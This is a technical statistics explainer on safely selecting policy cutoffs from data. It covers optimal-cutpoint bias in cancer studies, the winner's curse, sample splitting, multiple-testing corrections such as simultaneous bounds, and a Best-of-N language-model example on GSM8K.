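When a search tries many closely spaced cutoffs, the error rate depends mainly on the ratio of the largest group to the smallest. If the cutoffs affect between 10% and 50% of people, the ratio is 5. Extending the search down to 0.1% raises the ratio to 500, although it widens the range by less than 10 percentage points. Searching the very small groups also has little benefit, because even a large average effect on 0.1% of people is a small gain overall.

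### "Optimal cutpoints" in medicine

The best-documented example of this mistake comes from cancer research. Researchers measure a marker in each patient's tumour and try many cutpoints that split the patients into a high group and a low group. They then report the "optimal" cutpoint, which is the one with the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the marker were unrelated to the outcome).

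Miller and Siegmund showed in 1982 that the usual critical values are wrong for a cutpoint chosen in this way, and calculated the true error rates for large samples. Later researchers used their result to correct published p-values. Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, give the corrected value as approximately

φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln( (1 − ε)² / ε² ) + 4φ(z)/z,

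where z is the largest test statistic in the search, φ is the normal density, and ε is the share of patients excluded at each end of the marker's range. If the search covers the middle 80% of patients, ε is 0.1, and the best split must reach z = 3.05 instead of 1.96 to count as significant at 5%. As ε goes to zero the logarithm grows without limit, which is the problem of very small groups again. Software based on this formula has to exclude the extremes, and *PrognoScan*, a database for linking genes to cancer survival, leaves out the outer 10% at each end.

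Holländer and colleagues applied the method to 109 breast cancer patients. The marker was the percentage of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. At the best cutpoint, 10.7%, the p-value was 0.007, and patients above it had an estimated 2.37 times the risk of relapse, a second cancer or death. After correction, the p-value was 0.123.

They then randomly shuffled the marker values among the patients 100 times, which removes any real connection with survival, and repeated the search after each shuffle. The best cutpoint was significant at the 5% level in 44 of the 100 shuffled data sets. In a separate simulation of 1,000 data sets with no true effect, the rate was 43.2%. The correction reduced these rates to 5% in the shuffled data and 6.7% in the simulation.

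Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, puts the false positive rate from choosing an "optimal" cutpoint at around 40%, citing a 1994 paper he co-wrote. By the same calculation, a reported p-value of 0.002 should be about 0.05. In a quick look through a few recent issues of the *British Journal of Cancer*, Altman found three studies that had used the method or probably had. In one, correction raised the p-value for one marker from 0.0224 to 0.29 and for another from 0.0028 to 0.06.

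*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a 2026 study of a gene in brain tumours, showed that the problem still appears in new data by searching for the best cutpoint in three groups of patients. Correction raised the best cutpoint's p-value from 0.0041 to 0.094 in one group and from 0.0295 to 0.498 in another. The best cutpoints differed across the three groups, and high activity of the gene appeared to protect patients in one group but harm them in the other two. A cutpoint that reflects noise will vary like this from sample to sample. Holländer and colleagues mention 19 different cutpoints in the literature for the breast cancer marker alone.

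These error rates are higher than a typical safety test would have, because the medical studies use two-sided tests and search almost the whole range of the marker. They also compare the patients above a cutpoint with those below it, so either group can become very small. Mathematically, searching the middle 80% of the range is like searching nested groups whose sizes differ by a factor of 81. Pocock's 100 looks, where the sizes differ by a factor of 100, have an error rate of 37%, close to the roughly 40% in the cutpoint studies. Testing five candidate cutoffs between 10 and 50% raises the error rate much less.

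According to the guideline *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, splitting patients at the median or another percentile fixed in advance does not introduce bias. The medical evidence is therefore not a reason to avoid all cutoffs.

### Adopting the largest estimate when every change is harmful

Skipping the test is much worse than using an uncorrected one. When a policy has almost no effect, a single estimate of its effect is positive half the time. With five equally spaced nested cutoffs, at least one estimate is positive about 75% of the time, and with twenty, 87% of the time. An analyst who picks the cutoff with the largest positive estimate will change the policy that often, even if every change does slight harm.

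The same mechanism produced the error rate of more than 80% in Cho and colleagues' simulation of a harmful treatment. In that simulation, the baseline treats nobody, and the treatment lowers the outcome by 0.25 on average at every score.

Their simulated outcomes vary a great deal from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 19, so an effect of 0.25 is hard to see. With 12,000 cases, the doubly robust estimate of the gain from treating everyone has a standard error of about 0.2. The true gain is −0.25, and the estimate comes out positive roughly one time in nine. For a cutoff that treats only the top 5%, the true gain is −0.0125 and the standard error is about 0.046, so the estimate is positive almost 40% of the time. Near the baseline it is close to a coin toss, and a search over many cutoffs has many chances to find a positive estimate. (The paper's text gives 12,000 cases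 but the caption of its chart gives 2,000. A smaller sample would make the noise larger still.)

The 80% includes every worse policy, however small the loss. In this simulation, treating the top 1% lowers the average outcome by only 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for treating everyone. This is still a strong argument for a safety test, because in most of these cases the analyst would report an improvement when there was none.

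### Why the winning estimate is too high

Even when the chosen cutoff is a real improvement, its estimated gain tends to be too large. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows exactly how much. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the value. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes the same effect in choosing policies, and notes that management researchers have called it "post-decision surprise" and the "optimizer's curse".

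Each estimate can be right on average while the largest of them is not. Suppose that two policies have the same true gain. Whichever one has the better luck in the data wins, so the winning estimate contains more good luck than bad. In symbols,

E[ max τ̂(c) ] ≥ max E[ τ̂(c) ],

where the maximum runs over the candidates. The left side is the average of the winning estimate. The right side is the largest true gain if the estimates are unbiased, and the chosen policy can't have a true gain above that.

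Suppose the treatment in the invented trial had no effect. An analyst who chose the cutoff with the largest positive estimate, or kept the baseline and reported a gain of zero if no estimate was positive, would still report a gain of about 0.008 on average. That is more than a third of the 0.021 gain the trial estimated for treating the top 30%.

The bias is largest when several candidate cutoffs are about equally good, because chance then determines which one is selected. If one candidate is clearly the best, it is selected in almost every sample and its estimate needs little correction. Holländer and colleagues found the same pattern for medical cutpoints, where small and moderate effects were exaggerated most. In simulations by Faraggi and Simon (1996), the best cutpoint overstated the relative risk by about 10%. Larger samples also reduce the bias, which shrinks in proportion to the standard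 error.

A safety test adds a selection effect of its own, even with only one candidate. The policy that treats the top 20% in the invented trial has a standard error of 0.0089, so it passes an ordinary test only if its estimate is above about 0.0147. If its true gain were 0.010, adopting it would be correct, but any estimate high enough to pass would overstate the gain by at least 47%.

An inflated estimate also raises the lower bound computed from it. In a simulation by Holländer and colleagues with no true effect, ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the estimate for the selected cutoff contained the true value only 59.5% of the time. Statisticians have developed corrections for such estimates and their intervals. But Bastani and colleagues point out that correcting the estimate does not improve the policy, and that if the search has selected an ineffective one, an accurate estimate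 can only show that it is ineffective.

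## Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

The error rate rises when an analyst uses the same data to choose a cutoff and to test it. The analyst can avoid this by randomly splitting the cases into selection data, for choosing one cutoff, and test data, for testing it. The test then uses the ordinary critical value of 1.645, however many cutoffs the analyst compared. Cox introduced this kind of split in 1975, according to *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (Yin and Small, 2026).

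### Why one test needs no correction

Once the analyst has chosen a cutoff ĉ from the selection data, ĉ is a fixed number as far as the test data are concerned. The luck that made it look good came from the people in the selection data, and the test data contain other people. If ĉ is worse than the baseline, it passes with probability at most γ, just like a cutoff fixed in advance. Over all possible samples,

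Pr(adopting a worse cutoff) ≤ γ × Pr(choosing a worse cutoff),

which is never more than γ. (With a normal bound, this holds in large samples.) The number of cutoffs does not appear in the formula. A careless search makes the second factor larger, but it can't push the product above the limit. Its main cost is missed improvements.

The guarantee fails if the test outcomes influence the choice in any way. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies, requires the analyst to fix the candidates, the prediction models and even the tie-breaking rules before seeing the data for the final check. Cho and colleagues instead fit the prediction models for the doubly robust estimate within the test data, using cross-fitting. The analyst may also look at the covariates of the test cases, including their scores. Bastani and colleagues prove that the inverse-propensity estimate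 stays unbiased as long as the treatments and outcomes remain hidden. The analyst can therefore check beforehand that enough test cases lie between the cutoffs.

### High Confidence Policy Improvement

Thomas and colleagues built their method, High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), around such a split. The user sets a required performance level, and the method has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the data in the selection data and four fifths in the test data.
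2. For each policy in the search, use the selection data to estimate its performance and to predict the lower bound that the test data will give.
3. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches the required level, choose the one with the best estimated performance. If there are none, choose the policy with the highest predicted bound.
4. Compute the actual lower bound for that one policy from the test data. Adopt the policy if the bound reaches the required level, and otherwise change nothing.

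The prediction in step 2 uses the mean and standard deviation from the selection data but the sample size from the test data. Suppose 2,500 selection cases give an estimated gain of 0.025 with a standard error of 0.022. The lower bound from those cases alone would be about −0.011. With 10,000 test cases the standard error would be half as large, so the predicted bound is about 0.007. This is above zero, so the policy looks worth testing.

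With little selection data, the search tends to overfit and find a policy that seems sure to pass the test but then fails it. To counter this, Thomas and colleagues limit the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, with weight α on the new one. If α is 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time must keep a probability between 20% and 70%. They set α by cross-validation within the selection data. On the Mountain Car problem, this precaution reduced the number of recorded runs needed with the concentration bound from 900 to 400.

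### Weighing the gain against the chance of passing

Step 3 of HCPI treats the predicted bound as a yes-or-no matter. A policy with a predicted bound exactly at the required level has only about a 50% chance of passing, even if its estimate is right, yet it counts the same as one that is almost certain to pass. Cho and colleagues use a probability instead, in a procedure called CSPI (for "calibrated safe policy improvement"). They choose the cutoff with the largest value of

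τ̂(c) × P̂(c),

where P̂(c) is the predicted probability of passing. A cutoff that fails leaves the gain at zero, so the product estimates the gain that the analyst will end up with on average.

To find P̂(c), let s(c) be the standard error expected in the test data, which is the standard deviation of the contributions in the selection data divided by the square root of the number of test cases. If the true gain equals τ̂(c), the test estimate divided by s(c) is approximately normal, with mean τ̂(c)/s(c) and standard deviation 1. The cutoff passes if this ratio is above 1.645. The probability of that is

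P̂(c) = Φ( τ̂(c)/s(c) − 1.645 ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For an error limit other than 5%, another critical value replaces 1.645.

Suppose that the invented trial had 2,500 selection cases in addition to its 10,000 test cases, and that they gave these estimates for two of the candidates:

| Share treated | Estimated gain (selection data) | Expected standard error in the test | Predicted chance of passing | Gain × chance |
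|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.025 | 0.0110 | 74% | 0.0185 |
| 40% | 0.026 | 0.0126 | 66% | 0.0171 |

An analyst who chooses the cutoff with the largest estimated gain will pick the top 40%. An analyst using HCPI will also pick the top 40%, because both predicted bounds are above zero. An analyst using CSPI will pick the top 30%, which has an estimated gain 0.001 lower but a better chance of passing the safety test.

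On the test data, with a critical value of 1.645, the top 30% passes with a lower bound of about 0.003. The top 40% fails, so an analyst who had chosen it would have kept the baseline.

The predicted chances are too confident, because the formula treats the selection estimate as the true value. With a fifth of the data used for selection, that estimate has twice the standard error of the test estimate. Dividing τ̂(c)/s(c) − 1.645 by √(1 + 10,000/2,500), or 2.24, before applying Φ accounts for this error and lowers the 74% to about 61%. The winner's curse lowers it further. If every estimate is negative, the rule favors cutoffs that are almost certain to fail, because their products are closest to zero. In that case the analyst should keep the baseline.

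In Cho and colleagues' experiments, CSPI passed the safety test more often than an adapted version of HCPI, though it also used the more precise doubly robust estimate.

### Policies that are easier to prove better

Bastani and colleagues consider a policy's chance of passing the test when they design it, an approach they call inference-aware policy optimisation. Their baseline is the random assignment that produced the data, and their policies can assign each person a probability of treatment instead of a yes or no. They compare policies on expected gain and expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. The policies worth considering form a frontier, along which a higher gain always means a lower z-score.

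For a single treatment, the frontier has a simple form. Start from the probabilities in the trial, say 50% for everyone. Raise the probability for each person whom the treatment is expected to help, and lower it for each person whom it is expected to harm, by an amount proportional to

(expected effect) / (variance of that person's contribution to the estimate),

stopping at 0 or 1. Larger steps increase the gain. The z-score stays the same until the first person reaches 0 or 1, and after that it falls.

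The policy most certain to improve on the current one therefore stays close to it. In one of the paper's examples, two people benefit equally from treatment, but their outcomes have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Treating both gives an expected z-score of about 2. Treating the second person and leaving the first person's chance of treatment at almost 50% gives a z-score of about 10.

A cutoff policy can't adjust probabilities person by person, and applying a new cutoff to a random half of the cases doesn't raise the z-score, because it halves both the gain and the standard error. But choosing a different cutoff can raise the z-score in exchange for a smaller gain. Suppose the baseline treats nobody, the noise is equal at all scores, and the treatment effect falls in a straight line from the highest score to zero at the 30% mark. Treating the top 30% gives the largest gain. Treating the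 top 20% gives 89% of that gain and the highest z-score, which is 9% higher than for the top 30%.

Bastani and colleagues tried their method on a trial of 22 text messages that encouraged about 680,000 pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. A model fitted to 474,667 patients predicted that sending each person the best message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the 203,429 test patients, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. A policy from the frontier, which gave 47% of patients a fixed assignment and randomised the rest, had a similar estimated increase that was significant at the 95% level. Another policy, which randomised for everyone, had half that estimated increase, but it was significant at the 99% level.

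The paper labels the two policies by the confidence they reached on the test data, which suggests that the researchers picked them after seeing the results. If so, the significance levels overstate the evidence, as they would after any search on test data. However, the paper gives a formula for picking one policy beforehand, from the gain and z-score that the analyst hopes for.

The researchers also simulated the placement of refugees in different locations, with 9,455 test cases. When location made no difference to anyone's chance of finding work, no policy on the frontier was significantly better than the baseline. When it made a small difference, the policy with the highest predicted gain failed the test, while some other frontier policies passed even at the 99% level. With a larger difference, the highest-gain policy narrowly passed at the 95% level. The researchers simulated only one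 data set for each scenario, so the results illustrate the trade-off but can't show how often the method succeeds.

### What the split costs

Fava (2025) notes in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* that a single split leaves less data for both the choice and the test, and that the result depends on the random division.

Setting aside a fifth of the cases to choose the cutoff makes the standard error of the test 12% larger than with the full data, and setting aside half makes it 41% larger. Suppose the true gain from treating the top 20% in the invented trial is 0.020. If the analyst had fixed that cutoff in advance and tested it on all 12,500 cases, it would pass 80% of the time. With 10,000 test cases it would pass 72% of the time, and with 6,250 it would pass 55% of the time.

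The choice also becomes noisy. The selection estimates for the top 30% and the top 40% differed by 0.001, but the standard error of that difference is 0.0126, so their order could easily have been reversed. Even large differences can be hidden by noise. If the true gain is 0.020 for the top 20% and 0.010 for the top 50%, an analyst with 2,500 selection cases will still rank the top 50% higher about a third of the time. Cho and colleagues consider the choice of a single cutoff from so little data highly unstable, whichever rule the analyst uses.

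Finally, two analysts with the same data and the same method can reach different decisions because a computer randomly divided the cases differently. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, found large effects of this kind in published economics research. One example uses data on 390 candidates from an experiment with party primaries in Sierra Leone. The task was to use cross-validation, which also divides the data at random, to select which of 48 characteristics predicted a candidate's support among party officials. Some divisions led to a model with 14 characteristics and others to a model with none, and each result came up more than 20% of the time.

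Because the split is random, an analyst could keep drawing new splits until a cutoff passes. This means running many tests on the same people, so the error limit no longer holds. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the split before the analysis, for example by recording the seed of the random number generator. Averaging over many splits gives steadier results, but the splits share cases, and Fava shows that ordinary normal-distribution confidence intervals can then be too narrow when comparing two models.

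### How much data to use for the choice

Thomas et al. and Cho et al. both use 20% of the data for selection. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) uses only 5% of a medical data set (583 of 11,677 patient records) to choose its hypotheses.

Suppose again that there are two candidate cutoffs, with true gains of 0.020 for the top 20% and 0.010 for the top 50%. The analyst has 12,500 cases, uses some of them to estimate each candidate's gain, and tests the candidate with the larger estimate on the rest. We count a failed test as zero when computing the average gain.

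| Share of data for selection | Chooses the better cutoff | Better cutoff passes, if chosen | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 79% | 0.0101 |
| 10% | 63% | 77% | 0.0103 |
| 20% | 68% | 72% | 0.0103 |
| 35% | 73% | 64% | 0.0098 |
| 50% | 76% | 55% | 0.0087 |

Using 5% to 20% of the data to choose the cutoff works about equally well here, while an even split loses about 16% of the achievable gain. More selection data improves the choice, but it leaves less data for the test, and that loss outweighs the improvement.

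Yin and Small found a similar pattern in simulations of a related problem, which was to find out which of many outcomes a treatment affects. Power rose and then fell as the test share grew, and it was nearly flat around the peak. With 1,000 outcomes and 100 matched pairs, an analyst who carried only the most promising outcome forward could usually use anything from about a quarter to three quarters of the pairs for testing at little cost. In the setting where this approach had the least power, only test shares of 78 to 80% came close to the best result. For their own method, which screens the outcomes strictly and can carry several forward, Yin and Small recommend about 60%. (One passage assigns that 60% to the selection part, but the algorithm defines it as the test share.)

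A small selection part was also enough in most of the simulations in *Data-Driven Tuning in Kernel Specification Tests* (2025), a paper on checking whether a statistical model fits. With 400 test observations, tuning the test on 44 separate observations gave nearly the same power as tuning it on 200. In the one exception, the larger selection part raised the power from 52% to 60%.

Neither paper studied cutoffs, but their results support the same conclusion as the calculation. A fifth of the data is a sensible default for choosing a single cutoff, and tuning that share further would gain little.

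### When the chosen cutoff fails

Suppose the analyst chose the top 40% and it failed, but the top 30% would pass on the same test data. Trying the top 30% next would mean adopting a new policy if either candidate passes, which gives a worse policy two chances to be adopted. If neither candidate has any real gain, at least one of the two passes about 7% of the time. Trying all five candidates in turn until one passes has the same 13% error rate as testing them all.

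The analyst turns to the top 30% only because the first choice failed the test, so the choice of cutoff now depends partly on the test data. This is true even if the top 30% had already ranked second on the selection data.

Test data can also influence later candidates indirectly. Thomas and colleagues describe a version of HCPI that keeps collecting data and improving the policy, and that discards its test data after each change. A variant keeps the old test data. In the variant, earlier test results affect which policy runs next and therefore what data it collects. Those data shape later candidates, which are then tested on the old test data again. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small and recommend the variant in practice because its test set keeps growing, but their safety proof covers only the version that discards the data.

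The analyst can safely try a second candidate by collecting new test cases. Otherwise, the analyst has to plan both tests from the start and use a stricter critical value for each. *StepCOPS*, for example, divides the error limit by the number of candidates.

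## Testing several cutoffs at once with corrected bounds

An analyst can plan from the start to test several cutoffs on the same test data and subtract more than 1.645 standard errors from each estimate to make up for the extra chances of error. The list of cutoffs must not depend on the test outcomes. The analyst can choose the list using the selection data or write it down before seeing any data.

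### A free choice among the cutoffs that pass

Suppose there are k candidates, c1 to ck, each with a lower bound. The bounds are simultaneous if

Pr[ L(cj) ≤ τ(cj) for every j ] ≥ 1 − γ.

Ordinary lower bounds each hold with probability 1 − γ, but the probability that they all hold together is usually lower.

Suppose all k simultaneous bounds hold. If the analyst adopts a cutoff ĉ whose bound is above zero, then τ(ĉ) ≥ L(ĉ) > 0, so ĉ is better than the baseline. If no bound is above zero, the analyst keeps the baseline. The analyst can therefore adopt a worse policy only if at least one bound fails, which happens with probability at most γ.

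This argument holds however the analyst chooses among the cutoffs that pass. The analyst can take the one with the largest estimated gain, the largest lower bound or the cheapest change, or let a committee decide after seeing the test results. Schweisthal and colleagues use the same argument to prove their guarantee for Best-of-N sampling. Their rule picks the candidate with the largest lower bound, but the proof uses only that the bound is positive.

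The lower bound for the chosen cutoff also remains valid, so the analyst can report that the gain is at least L(ĉ). The point estimate of the gain still tends to be too high because of the winner's curse.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the overall error limit γ equally among the k candidate cutoffs, so each has a limit of γ/k. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most k × γ/k = γ, however the estimates are correlated. With five candidates and an overall limit of 5%, each test has a limit of 1%, and the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.33.

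The Bonferroni correction works with any kind of lower bound. In Hoeffding's bound, it replaces ln(1/γ) with ln(k/γ), which increases the amount subtracted from the estimate by 24% for five candidates. With a normal bound, the increase is 41%.

Sture Holm's 1979 refinement uses each candidate's p-value, which here is the smallest error limit at which the candidate would pass on its own. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with γ/k, the second with γ/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For five candidates and a 5% limit, the critical values are 2.33, 2.24, 2.13, 1.96 and 1.645.

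To see why this is safe, suppose that m of the k candidates are worse than the baseline, and consider the first of these to pass. Only better candidates can have passed before it, and there are at most k − m of them, so Holm's method compared its p-value with a limit no higher than γ/m. An error can therefore occur only if at least one of the m worse candidates has a p-value of γ/m or less, which has probability at most m × γ/m = γ.

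Holm's method never passes fewer cutoffs than Bonferroni and can pass more, which gives a wider choice. But its first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's, so a safety test using either method adopts a new policy in exactly the same samples and has the same pass rate.

### Bounds from the joint distribution of the estimates

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which no two bounds fail in the same sample. The bounds for nested cutoffs often fail together, so a critical value that accounts for this overlap can be smaller.

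The bound for one cutoff fails if its standardised error, (τ̂(c) − τ(c)) divided by the standard error, is above the critical value. At least one of the k bounds fails if the largest standardised error is above it. The right critical value is therefore the 1 − γ quantile of that maximum, which the maximum exceeds with probability γ.

In large samples, the errors follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, whatever the true gains are. Cho and colleagues estimate its covariance matrix from the test data and find the quantile by simulation. With the sign corrected, the algorithm is:

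1. For every test case i and candidate cj, compute the case's contribution ψi(cj) to the estimated gain. Average the contributions to get τ̂(cj).
2. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ̂. Its entry for candidates j and l is the average over the n test cases of (ψi(cj) − τ̂(cj)) × (ψi(cl) − τ̂(cl)).
3. Draw a normal vector V with k entries, mean zero and covariance matrix Σ̂.
4. Standardise the vector by dividing each entry Vj by √Σ̂jj, and record the largest result.
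5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The critical value z* is the 1 − γ quantile of the recorded maxima.
6. Compute L(cj) = τ̂(cj) − z* × √(Σ̂jj/n) for each candidate.

Cho and colleagues use 10,000 draws, so with γ = 5%, z* is the 9,500th smallest maximum. For five candidates like those in the invented trial, the simulation error in z* is about 0.02.

Economists call the result a sup-t band. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2017), in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, compared it with other bands that put the same number of standard errors around every estimate. The sup-t band is the narrowest of these that still covers all the true values together. Its critical value falls to the ordinary one only if the estimates are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, it equals the Šidák value, which gives each candidate an error limit of 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/k). The Bonferroni value is slightly larger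 still, by at most about 4% at the usual error limits. (For one-sided bounds, this ranking requires that the correlations are not negative, which is true of nested cutoffs.)

In the paper's two applications, the overlap mattered more than that 4%. The sup-t band was about 35% narrower than Bonferroni's for the estimated response of economic output to a change in monetary policy, and 15% narrower for a regression coefficient estimated with different sets of control variables.

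### A sign error in the published algorithm

Algorithm 2 of Cho and colleagues gives the wrong bounds if implemented as printed. It takes the smallest standardised entry of each simulated vector and defines the critical value as the lower γ quantile of these minima. That quantile is negative, about −2.12 for the five candidates in the invented trial. The next line subtracts the critical value times the standard error from each estimate, which adds 2.12 standard errors and produces an upper bound instead of a lower one.

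With this error, all five candidates would pass, and so would a candidate with an estimated gain of −0.010 and a standard error of 0.0141. A policy with no effect would pass about 98% of the time. The analyst can correct the error by using the upper 1 − γ quantile of the maxima or by reversing the sign of the printed quantile. The two corrections are equivalent because the normal distribution is symmetric.

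The same sign error appears in Algorithm 4, which chooses the candidates for the test. Algorithm 2 also gives the standard deviations as the diagonal of Σ̂^(−1/2), but they should be the square roots of the diagonal entries of Σ̂. The researchers' code probably had the right sign, since their procedure stayed within the error limit when they simulated a harmful treatment.

Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller give the algorithm with the correct sign, but for two-sided intervals, so they take the absolute value of each entry before finding the maximum. A safety test should leave out the absolute values. Keeping them would raise the critical value in the invented trial to 2.41, making the test even stricter than Bonferroni.

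### The multiplier bootstrap

The multiplier bootstrap finds the same critical value without computing a covariance matrix. For each case, the computer draws a random number ξi from the standard normal distribution and uses it for all the candidates. It then calculates

max over j of (1/√n) × Σi ξi × (ψi(cj) − τ̂(cj)) / σ̂j,

where σ̂j is the standard deviation of the contributions for candidate j. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the 1 − γ quantile of the results is the critical value.

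Using one random number per case preserves the correlation between overlapping candidates. If a case is in several of the nested groups, a large ξi moves all of their totals together. For a given data set, the totals are exactly normal with covariance matrix Σ̂, so this method and the simulation above differ only by simulation error. The multiplier bootstrap is convenient when there are thousands of candidates and Σ̂ would be very large.

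Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, proved that the method can work even when there are more candidates than cases. If the contributions are bounded, it is enough for (ln k)^7/n to shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. This result concerns growing samples and doesn't guarantee accuracy at any particular size. With 100 candidates, (ln 100)^7 is about 44,000, more than the number of test cases in the invented trial.

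Very small groups also remain a problem. If a cutoff changes treatment for only 0.1% of people, the normal approximation depends on about ten of the 10,000 test cases in the invented trial, and changing the critical value won't make it reliable.

### The five candidates in the invented trial

The five candidates have the same correlations as five equally spaced looks at a clinical trial, so their critical value is the one in Pocock's design. SAS's manual *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* explains that this design uses the same critical value at every look. For five looks and a one-sided limit of 5%, the value is about 2.12. The R function *PocockBound* calculates it for any number of evenly spaced tests.

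| Share treated | Uncorrected bound (1.645) | Simultaneous bound (2.12) | Bonferroni bound (2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0036 | 0.0006 | −0.0007 |
| 20% | 0.0053 | 0.0010 | −0.0008 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | −0.0022 | −0.0045 |
| 40% | −0.0038 | −0.0098 | −0.0124 |
| 50% | −0.0133 | −0.0200 | −0.0229 |

Without a correction, the top 10%, 20% and 30% pass, as before. With simultaneous bounds, the top 10% and 20% pass, and the analyst can adopt either. With Bonferroni, no cutoff passes. None passes with Holm's method either, because the smallest p-value, 0.0127, is above the method's first limit of 0.01.

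The last two columns use the same data and error limit and differ only in how they allow for overlap. If the five estimates had been independent, the simultaneous critical value would have been 2.32, and the analyst would have kept the baseline.

A step-down method combines Holm's idea with the joint distribution. After the top 10% and the top 20% have passed, the analyst recalculates the critical value for the three remaining candidates. It falls from 2.12 to about 1.92. The ratio for the top 30% is also 1.92 to two decimal places, so it is unclear whether that candidate passes.

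The advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of nested candidates:

| Candidates | Bonferroni | Independent estimates (Šidák) | Nested, equally spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.12 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.27 |

Adding cutoffs between existing ones raises the critical value for simultaneous bounds only slightly, because neighbouring estimates are almost the same. Testing every whole percentage from 10% to 50% gives 41 candidates and a critical value of about 2.3. A Bonferroni correction gives about the same value for five candidates, but 3.03 for 41.

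Even the smaller correction makes each candidate less likely to pass. Suppose that the true gain from treating the top 20% is 0.020. That candidate passes 72% of the time if tested alone, 55% of the time with simultaneous bounds for all five candidates, and 46% of the time with Bonferroni. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the test needs 42% more cases with simultaneous bounds than it would for that candidate alone, and 62% more with Bonferroni. In return, the other four candidates also have a chance to pass.

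### Bonferroni with five policies that can defer

Sawarni and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction in a method that generates its own candidates. Their learning algorithm can defer on some people and receives a small bonus each time it does. They run it on the training data with five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20, and let the baseline policy decide wherever the algorithm defers. Each run produces one candidate, and a higher bonus makes the candidate more cautious because the algorithm defers more often.

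On the test data, each candidate gets a lower bound with an error limit of 1%. The method starts with the smallest bonus and adopts the first policy whose bound is above zero. The order doesn't affect safety because the Bonferroni limit covers all five tests.

The researchers simulated people with five characteristics, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The treatment effect was 2(X1 + X2 − 1), so treatment helped exactly those people whose first two characteristics added up to more than 1. One set of simulations varied the noise in the outcomes, and another varied how far the baseline fell short of the best policy. Sample sizes ranged from 200 to 5,000. (The main text gives 100 repetitions per setting, and the appendix gives 500.)

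The method adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 500 cases or fewer, a simpler method that tested only the policy with the highest estimated value on the training data, using the ordinary critical value, did better. With 1,000 cases or more, the five-candidate method improved on the baseline most often and had the largest average gain among the policies it adopted. It also beat both versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement.

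The larger critical value probably explains part of the weakness in small samples. The learning algorithm also splits its training data in half, which leaves little data for each step when there are only a few hundred cases. But the comparison can't separate the effect of testing five candidates from the effect of letting them defer. The candidates probably overlap a good deal, since all five come from the same training data and follow the same baseline where they defer. If so, simultaneous bounds would have a critical value below 2.33, and candidates would pass more often.

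### Simultaneous bounds for Best-of-N sampling

Schweisthal and colleagues use simultaneous bounds to choose N, the number of answers from which a scorer picks the best. The baseline is N = 1. The candidates are the eight powers of two from 2 to 256, and the lower bound for each is

L(N) = Δ̂(N) − z* × τ̂(N)/√n.

Here Δ̂(N) is the estimated gain over one answer, and τ̂(N) is the standard deviation of the contributions to that estimate. The critical value z* comes from the multiplier bootstrap with 2,000 draws and a 5% error limit. If any bounds are positive, the rule selects the N with the largest bound.

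The researchers tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with three small language models and two scorers. They stored 512 answers to each question. They used 3,500 questions to fit a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, and 3,973 others to choose N. In each of 100 repetitions, they revealed whether one randomly chosen answer to each of the 3,973 questions was correct. They ranked that answer's score against the scores of the other stored answers, and the doubly robust estimate also used the fitted model's predictions for those other answers. They then measured the accuracy of the chosen N on another 1,319 questions.

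The harm rate is the share of repetitions in which the chosen N was less accurate than a single answer. With the weaker scorer, OASST, the harm rates were:

| Language model | Largest estimate, doubly robust | Simultaneous bound, doubly robust | Largest estimate, inverse-propensity | Simultaneous bound, inverse-propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53% | 12% | 44% | 0% |
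| Qwen3.5-4B | 73% | 14% | 77% | 1% |

For Qwen, a single answer was the best choice, so every departure from that baseline did harm. Simultaneous bounds prevented most of these errors, but the harm rate with the doubly robust estimate was still 14%, above the 5% limit. The simulation error was only about 3.5 percentage points.

The researchers attribute the excess to intervals that are too narrow at large N. An answer counts heavily towards the estimate for N = 256 only if it scores near the very top of the model's answers, and few of the revealed answers do. The effective sample size falls from 3,973 questions at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. For Qwen with this scorer, the 95% doubly robust intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time at N = 256. The inverse-propensity intervals were much wider and contained it 94% of the time.

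When the researchers added N = 512, the effective sample size there was about 10, and the doubly robust harm rate for Qwen rose from 14% to 33%. The inverse-propensity rate stayed at 1%. A larger critical value can correct for the number of candidates, but it assumes that each estimate is close to normal with an accurate standard error. (Some of the harm may also come from differences between the questions used to choose N and those used to measure accuracy, since all 100 repetitions used the same two sets.)

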